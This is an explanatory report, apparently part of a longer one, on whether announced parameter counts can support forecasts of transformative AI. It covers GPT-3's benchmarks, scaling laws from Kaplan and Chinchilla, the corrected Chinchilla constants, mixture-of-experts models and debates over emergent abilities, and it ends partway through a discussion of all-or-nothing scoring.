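# Forecasting transformative AI from announced model size

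## What was announced in 2020 and what a forecast from model size claims

In May 2020 the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a program that continues text a user gives it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network and the usual measure of its size. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion. Some observers took this growth, more than a hundredfold in fifteen months, as a sign that AI would soon change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a forecast is a claim about whole societies based on a number that a developer has published, often with no stated reasoning connecting the two.

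### Basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, build the probability of a passage x out of the probabilities of its parts, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The parts are called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. For GPT-3, a token averages about 0.7 words. A program that can supply these probabilities can also write, by using them to draw a next token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

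Training sets the parameters' values. The model predicts the next token throughout an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. On the Penn Treebank, a test collection that predates the modern internet, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5, which corresponds to a fall in loss from 3.58 to 3.02.

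Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, counts six operations per parameter for every token processed in training: one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and about four more to work out the corrections to the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The customary unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

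A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers compare models. Before GPT-3, they usually fine-tuned a model before testing it, meaning they trained it further on thousands of examples of the task being tested. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 few-shot, meaning they typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

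GPT-3 has nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, but is larger. Brown and colleagues changed only the pattern by which some layers look back at earlier tokens. They doubled the number of layers from 48 to 96, made each layer almost eight times as wide, and doubled the length of text the model could take in at once to 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had likewise introduced GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with over ten times the parameters and over ten times the data.

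The training text changed much more than the design. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved of. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of raw web crawl down to 570 gigabytes by comparing it with text of known quality. The filtered crawl alone was about fourteen times the size of GPT-2's training set, and OpenAI added books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection to it.

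"117 times larger" refers only to parameters. Training data and compute rose at the same time, so a reader cannot tell from that number which of the three was responsible for any improvement. Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to compute. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens and used about 49 petaflop/s-days of compute. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 had more than seven times as many parameters but used only about 55 petaflop/s-days, because it trained on far fewer tokens.

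Those smaller versions make the paper useful for the present question. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, all on 300 billion tokens. The version closest in size to GPT-2, with 1.3 billion parameters, took 27.5 petaflop/s-days, less than a hundredth of what the largest took. Because the amount of training text is the same for all eight, differences in performance come from parameters and the compute that goes with them, whereas a comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-2 doesn't control for the amount of text.

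The size of the jump also depends on the starting point. The hundredfold figure compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's own GPT-2. Between the two announcements, other groups trained models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest of these (leaving aside sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token). ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, having at first withheld it for fear of misuse. That was less than seven months before GPT-3, so the public may also have experienced the jump as hundredfold.

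### How GPT-3 performed

Brown and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each of their eight models over 42 benchmarks. The average rose with size, and it rose faster when the models had worked examples in the prompt than when they had only an instruction. The authors themselves warned against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark, and it does hide a very wide spread:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
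|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| RACE (high school) | Answer questions from English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of questions about a text | 44.3 | 74.4 |

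The TriviaQA result is the most striking of these because the system that had scored 68.0 was fine-tuned for the task and could search 21 million documents, whereas GPT-3 answered from its parameters alone. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and on QuAC it fell 13 points short of a baseline built on a much older kind of model. On ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the seven smaller models stayed at about 33%, which is chance. GPT-3 reached 40% on the last of the benchmark's three rounds and less on the other two.

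For people who wanted to see GPT-3 as momentous, its prose was better evidence than its size. American participants could tell whether a short news article was written by GPT-3 or a human only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the paper, Brown and colleagues concluded modestly that very large language models might be "an important ingredient" in adaptable, general language systems. They thought scaling up pure text prediction would probably run into limits, and suggested getting past them with learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and training on images.

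### What "transformative" means

The word "revolutionary" can refer to several largely unrelated things. It can mean a notable research result, such as GPT-3, a single model that could attempt dozens of tasks without retraining. It can also mean a commercial success, which does not require a record-breaking model. According to the AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual report on the field, Google and Microsoft had both put the language model BERT into their search engines. The large version of BERT has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. Finally, it can mean a technology that transforms one sector but leaves the rest of life much as it was.

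Transformative AI is a much stronger notion. Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept underestimating how large a change this meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, his colleague Muehlhauser blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other, including those during the Black Death and both world wars.

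Writers use "transformative AI" in different senses, which matters when reading old predictions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Only this top level matches what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser mean by "transformative AI", and this report uses the term in their sense from here on.

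A comparison with the industrial revolution is hard to measure, so some researchers have expressed it in terms of economic growth. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson quotes his colleague Ajeya Cotra's version, which is AI that makes gross world product (the total output of the world economy) grow by roughly 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. The factor of ten matches the acceleration during the industrial revolution. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in less than four years at 20%. Davidson asks about "explosive growth", meaning more than 30% a year, and calls such a rate wholly unprecedented. Output per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half.

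*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens this further by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, since an economy that lost half its output and then grew by 40% would pass a test of growth alone while still being poorer than before the loss.

These definitions don't refer to how the AI works. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Daniel Filan asked Cotra whether this left the idea too vague. She thought it helped communicate what people actually care about. But a small model could meet the definitions and a gigantic one could fail to, so a forecast from model size needs a further argument linking the number of parameters to transformative AI.

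### The three links

That argument has three links.

- **Size to prediction error.** A larger model predicts text better. Brown and colleagues found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, continuing an earlier trend across two more orders of magnitude with only slight deviation. The formulas for such curves are called scaling laws.
- **Prediction error to abilities.** A model that predicts text better can do more things that people want done. GPT-3's average over 42 benchmarks supports this in general, and its results on WiC and ANLI show how little the general trend reveals about a particular task.
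- **Abilities to effects on the world.** People put the new abilities to use, on a scale large enough to move the world economy.

Each link converts one quantity into another: parameters into loss, loss into test scores, and test scores into output. The definition of transformative AI sets a threshold, so a forecaster who knows only the direction of each conversion cannot tell whether 175 billion parameters, or a hundred times that many, would reach it.

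The whole chain is also less likely to hold than any single link. If someone gives each of the three links an 80% chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the chain has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a link fails, transformative AI could still arrive soon by another route, but the announced model size would no longer support that forecast.

GPT-2 gives a small example of how the last link can fail to follow from the others. OpenAI at first withheld the model because it worried about fake news and spam. Brown and colleagues later reported that, on forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, they had found plenty of talk about misusing GPT-2 after its release, less experimentation, and no successful deployment. GPT-2 could write plausible text, but its output was too unreliable to save anyone much labour.

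Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in a version of their paper revised after GPT-3 appeared, come close to making the whole inference from model size to transformative AI. They cite GPT-3's few-shot results and evidence that the gains from scaling had not levelled off, and conclude that larger language models are a plausible path to economic effects like those of electricity. They label this an example rather than a prediction. They associate change on the scale of the industrial revolution with systems that can perform most economically relevant tasks, a prospect they call more speculative.

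### What makes a prediction checkable

A launch prediction is a claim about a technology's future effects, made when the technology is announced or released and before it is widely used. Many such claims are too vague to turn out wrong. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that large language models "could have significant societal impacts" and listed writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents among the likely uses. Both now exist, but OpenAI did not say when they would arrive or how widely they would be used. Its prediction would have been just as correct if the products had taken forty years or found only a few thousand customers.

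A prediction needs a date, a measure and a threshold to be checkable. "GPT-3 will change everything" has none of these, while "Gross world product will exceed 130% of its previous maximum in some year before 2050" has all three, so anyone with the statistics can check it. The drawback of such a demanding test is that the result comes late. Muehlhauser allows that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution might be more or less locked in before it is realised, in which case the growth figures would for a time make a correct forecast look wrong.

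Forecasts given as probabilities are harder to score, but they can still be scored. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of being developed by 2036. Neither outcome would refute that estimate on its own, so one would have to judge it alongside many other forecasts from the same source. But the estimate is useful as a baseline because it predates GPT-2 by three years and GPT-3 by four. For someone who already gave transformative AI a 10% chance in 2016, GPT-3's size is informative only if it should change that probability, and a forecast based on size should include how much the probability should change.

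## From parameter count to prediction error

Researchers can test how size affects prediction error by training models of many sizes and measuring the loss of each. A group at OpenAI did this four months before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and derived a formula relating loss to parameter count. In 2020, that formula was the best reason to expect a model with 175 billion parameters to predict text better than one with 1.5 billion. But it assumed plenty of training text, and experiments published two years later showed that GPT-3 and its successors had been trained on far too little.

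### The formula available in 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss L of a language model falls with its number of parameters N as follows:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor multiplies the loss by the same amount whatever the starting size. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The constant N_c depends on how one splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.

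The models behind the formula ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. Kaplan and colleagues trained them on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of web pages, with about 23 billion tokens. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, using about half a million tokens per update. That is roughly 130 billion tokens, or about six passes through the collection. N leaves out the parameters in the tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers. When Kaplan and colleagues included those tables, models of different depths no longer fell on a single line. With the tables excluded, a model's shape made little difference. A model with only six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model shaped like GPT-2. This made it reasonable to treat GPT-3, which has almost the same architecture as GPT-2, as a point further along the same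 curve.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and 117^−0.076 is about 0.70. The formula therefore puts GPT-3's loss about 30% below GPT-2's, at 1.60 instead of 2.30.

That calculation extrapolates well beyond the data, since GPT-3 is 117 times larger than the largest model in the fit. The extrapolation is less risky than it sounds, because the fit already covered six orders of magnitude in size, and Brown and colleagues found that the related trend in compute held up to GPT-3.

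The calculation also assumes that data is not the limit. L(N) describes models trained on plenty of text until further training hardly helps. For limited text, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a fuller formula, in which D is the number of tokens in the training set:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here α_N is 0.076, α_D is 0.103, N_c is 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c is 1.8 × 10¹³. By this formula, if OpenAI had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model on the 22 billion tokens of WebText2 that Kaplan and colleagues used for training, the larger model's loss would have been only 13% lower (2.01 against 2.31). With 300 billion tokens for each, it would have been 26% lower. So even in 2020 a careful reader could see that the same increase in parameters reduced loss by about twice as much when there was enough text.

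### Parameters or text

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only to the power 0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text.

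Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models and stopping well before the loss levelled off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice looks odd next to their formulas, in which loss falls slightly faster with more data than with more parameters. They recommended this because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach any given loss.

Developers largely followed this advice. Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all appeared within two years of GPT-3. The largest had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but all three were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3.

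In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revisited how to divide computing power between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. The smallest models had too little capacity, and the largest used up the budget before they had processed much text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. This best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.51. The other two analyses gave 0.50 and 0.46 for size. All three imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a model twice as large needs about twice as much text.

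Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, one that suited about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run the learning rate is still high, and the loss is worse than it would be if the schedule ended at that point. Their figures for shorter training were therefore too pessimistic, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought had contributed to the emphasis on size. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best size does not follow quite the same trend at larger scales. However, Porian and colleagues, in a 2024 study reviewed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*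 (2025), reproduced the discrepancy and found that the lowering of the learning rate was not essential to it. They traced the gap to the length of the warm-up at the start of training, the tuning of the algorithm that updates the parameters, and the compute used by a model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had not counted.

### Why a smaller model can have a lower loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula of their own:

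L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It should correspond to the entropy of the text, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A / N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, which remains even if the model is trained perfectly. B / D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The constants in the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

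For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4 / (1.5 × 10⁹)^0.34, which is 0.31. The data penalty is 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, which is 0.25. Adding E gives a loss of 2.25. The same calculation for three real models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of GPT-2's size | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | 0.31 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
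| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their analysis. It has well under half of GPT-3's parameters, which raises its size penalty by 0.02, but training on more text lowers its prediction error by 0.09.

The penalties for model size and data are added together, so more parameters can never remove the data penalty. Going from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters eliminates four-fifths of the size penalty, leaving little to gain from further growth. Doubling GPT-3's parameters would lower its predicted loss by 0.013, while doubling its training text would take the same compute and lower the loss by 0.044. With these constants, even a model with infinitely many parameters would only reach a loss of 1.94 on 300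 billion tokens, no better than Chinchilla.

Chinchilla took almost twice as much compute to train as GPT-3, so the comparison is not quite fair. But with the compute it used for GPT-3, OpenAI could have trained a 50-billion-parameter model on 1.05 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.96. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that justifying 175 billion parameters would take 3.7 to 4.2 trillion tokens, at least twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

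The two formulas predict quite different reductions in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the jump in size that caused the excitement in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues' L(N) predicts a 30% reduction, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with 300 billion tokens for both models, predicts only 11%. The actual reduction on the Penn Treebank was 16%. This is a rough check, because the two models trained on different text and nobody fitted either formula to that test. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who relied on L(N) alone would have been right about the direction but greatly overestimated the improvement.

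### Chinchilla against Gopher

The cleanest evidence that size can mislead comes from comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, two models that DeepMind trained with the same amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues used smaller runs to predict that the best size for that much compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much text.

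On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75. This means Chinchilla's loss was about 4% lower, compared with the 3% the formula predicts. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%, though Gopher did better in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also did better than Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on nearly all the tests they shared.

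Hoffmann and colleagues caution that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages already, which is a reason to discount the WikiText result somewhat. They also changed the algorithm that updates the parameters and slightly changed how the text was split, so size and data are not the only differences. And they could afford only two comparable runs at this scale. None of this seems likely to explain why a model with a quarter of the parameters performed better so consistently, especially when its developers had predicted the result.

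Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it shouldn't be used as a general rule for judging announcements. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter and Gopher about one, so both were clearly trained on too little text. But a developer who expects millions of users also has to pay for running the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Such a developer may deliberately train a small model on far more text than the ratio suggests, and its parameter count would then make it look weaker than it is.

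### The dispute over the constants

The accuracy of the formula's predictions depends on its five constants, and at least some of the values Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked them in *Chinchilla Scaling* without the original data. They took a chart from the original paper that showed each model as a dot coloured by its loss, read the dots' positions and colours from the image file, and recovered 240 usable runs. The published formula fitted these runs badly.

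There were two causes. First, the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run because β is an exponent on a very large number. Second, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, as the original authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains why they reported an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent for the best model size. Establishing a range that narrow would have taken some 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500.

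Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The corrected formula gives a prediction error of 2.26 for the model of GPT-2's size, 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The order is the same and the first two values barely change, so the general argument still holds. The original constants implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 it had. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two analyses.

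The new constants change some finer conclusions. Chinchilla's advantage over GPT-3 falls from 0.07 to 0.03. The result about infinitely many parameters no longer holds, because a model of roughly 2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens, though it would take nearly seven times the compute. The most important change for long-range forecasts is that E rises from 1.69 to 1.82, and GPT-3's distance from a perfect predictor shrinks from 0.31 to 0.19. Both sets of constants describe existing models tolerably well, but the new set leaves more than a third less room for improvement.

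Later work has supported the main result and improved the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its advice on dividing compute held up. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas and extrapolates more accurately than Hoffmann and colleagues' version in most tests. On one full set of runs, the new formula cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but by only 6% at the most distant points, which matter most to a forecaster.

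### Total and active parameters

All these formulas describe dense models, such as GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, which use every parameter for every token. Most large models now are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For them, "the number of parameters" can mean either the total or the number used per token, and the two can be very different.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. A small component, the router, selects a few experts to process each token. The model's memory use depends on its total parameters, but the arithmetic per token depends on its active parameters, the ones used for that token. Training compute therefore becomes 6 × active parameters × tokens.

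Arcee AI's Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Its router picks 4 of 256 experts per token, or 1.56%. The active share of the whole model is about twice that, 3.25%, because some parts of the model process every token. Arcee AI compared this design with five others and found that the proportion of experts in use ranged from 0.78% in Llama 4 Maverick to 6.25% in one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Because this proportion varies eightfold, two models with the same total parameter count can need very different amounts of compute to process the same text.

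Total parameters therefore grew much faster than the compute needed to run the models. In 2021, Google's Switch Transformer had well over a trillion parameters, several times as many as any dense model at the time. The design has since become standard. The top ten open models all used it, according to *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* by NVIDIA, which sells the hardware that runs them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, according to NVIDIA's guide to running it.

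Experts that are inactive for one token are used for others, so a model with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion can store more than a dense model with 13 billion, though how much more is hard to state in general. In experiments that Hoffmann and colleagues cite, the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew, but those experiments kept the amount of text fixed and may have underestimated the benefit. Neither the active nor the total parameter count can therefore simply replace N in the older formulas.

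### A model with sixteen times GPT-3's parameters

Microsoft AI (2026), Microsoft's model-building division, announced MAI-Base-2 in October 2026 in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and its pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, as Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reported from the announcement. If one takes its training text to be about 50 trillion tokens, the comparison with GPT-3 comes out like this:

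| | GPT-3 | MAI-Base-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 2.8 trillion | 16 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 80 billion | 0.46 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 50 trillion | about 170 |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.14 × 10²³ | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ | about 75 |

We can check the token count against the hardware figures. Each of the 16,000 chips would have had to average about 460 trillion operations a second to complete 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 38 days, which is well within these chips' capability. Even with half as many tokens, training the model would have taken nearly 40 times as much compute as training GPT-3.

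MAI-Base-2 is sixteen times as large as GPT-3 if one counts all its parameters, but less than half as large if one counts only the active ones. Neither ratio shows how much compute increased. The choice also changes the loss predicted using Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, which is 1.83 if N is the 80 billion active parameters and 1.77 if N is the full 2.8 trillion. That difference is as large as the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Neither value is a serious estimate of MAI-Base-2's actual loss, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, different text and the training methods of 2022.

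Training methods have changed a great deal. Microsoft found that MAI-Base-2's training recipe needs 6.3 to 12.7 times less compute than that of its predecessor, MAI-Base-1, to reach similar results. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the report on the model built on MAI-Base-1, gives 35 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. MAI-Base-2 is 2.8 times larger by total parameters and 2.3 times larger by active ones, but these ratios don't show the change in method. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a larger reduction in compute, matching a leading open model's loss with about a fiftieth of the compute, roughly half of what GPT-3 took.

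### How far the parameter count predicts loss

A developer who knows both N and D, and keeps the method and the kind of text the same, can predict a larger model's loss quite accurately from the losses of smaller ones. Hoffmann and colleagues used such predictions to choose Chinchilla's size before training it. These predictions are useful inside a laboratory, where all the numbers are available.

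Announcements usually give only a model's parameter count, which is compatible with a wide range of losses. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, a dense model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters has a loss of 2.00 when trained on 300 billion tokens and 1.88 when trained on 3.7 trillion. Under that formula, with training data held at 300 billion tokens, no increase in parameters could lower the loss to 1.88. For GPT-3, OpenAI published more than the parameter count, including results for smaller models trained on the same amount of text. A forecaster in 2020 therefore had good grounds to say that size had lowered the loss, but much weaker grounds to assume that the next hundredfold increase in parameters would lower it as much.

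Some recent models have published losses, so forecasters don't need to infer them from size. OpenAI published a record of its models' losses in November 2026, and Microsoft responded with its own model's loss on OpenAI's test text. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, gives the loss as 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's figure is less than half of Chinchilla's 1.94, but the two aren't directly comparable, because some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. Forecasters can compare models tested on the same text, with the loss measured in the same way, without knowing their parameter counts.

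## From prediction error to new abilities

The eight models in the GPT-3 paper predicted text a little better with each increase in size, along a smooth curve, but their arithmetic improved abruptly. Brown and colleagues gave every model 2,000 random problems of each type and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. Each model with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved fewer than one in eight of the two-digit additions. The model with 13 billion solved more than half, and the full GPT-3 solved them all.

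### GPT-3's arithmetic

These are few-shot scores for all eight models on five tasks, in percent:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Restoring rotated words | SAT analogies | Reversing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.7 | 42.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 0.2 |
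| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 16.7 | 48.4 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 21.9 | 51.9 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.7 | 53.5 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 65.2 | 0.4 |

The model has to turn a rotated word, such as "lyinevitab", back into "inevitably". The analogies come from an old American college entrance exam, and guessing would get 20% of them right.

As their loss fell steadily, the same models improved suddenly at addition, gradually at rotated words and analogies, and hardly at all at reversing words. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula puts the difference in loss between the 6.7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models at less than 2%, which gives no reason to expect accuracy on two-digit addition to rise from 12% to 56%. Addition is unusual, though. Brown and colleagues describe the improvement on most of their tasks as relatively smooth.

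GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. A search of the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions found only 17, and many of the model's mistakes were ones a person might make, such as failing to carry a one. Its accuracy also fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and under 10% on five-digit ones.

The model size at which addition appears depends on how many examples the prompt includes. With one worked example, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73% of two-digit additions right, more than it got with fifty examples. With no examples, it got 15%, and the full GPT-3 got only 77%. A tester would therefore have placed the jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters using no examples, but between 6.7 and 13 billion using one.

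### The claim of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases like this. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As models get larger, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

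If this is right, a larger model might acquire an important ability without warning, which supports people who expect dramatic change. But forecasters couldn't say what the ability would be or how large the model would have to be, so any particular prediction based on model size would be hard to defend.

In the results that Wei and colleagues report, the size at which an ability appears differs between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On the MMLU exam questions, the first model to do clearly better than guessing had 175 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family and 280 billion in the Gopher family, but Chinchilla did so with 70 billion. Wei and colleagues caution that better data can give a smaller model the same ability.

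Researchers found the same pattern in techniques for using models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, began to help only at around 100 billion parameters. In one experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and began to help at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design, so the apparent threshold depended partly on which models the first group used.

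Results on WiC, the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than chance, misled forecasters in the opposite direction. Scores stayed flat across eight model sizes, which in 2020 looked like good evidence that size would not help. Brown and colleagues suspected the design, because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and they proposed building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla, which also reads left to right, failed the test too. Then Google's PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, scored above chance, although its 62-billion-parameter version had not.

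### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues instead that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. A model may improve steadily at each part of a task while its score stays near zero, because the test gives no credit until every part is right.

Suppose a task has a five-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵:

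| Chance that a digit is right | Digits right on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 of 5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 of 5 | 77% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 greatly increases both the average number of correct digits and the number of fully correct answers. A further rise to 0.95 adds less than one correct digit on average but more than doubles the number of fully correct answers.

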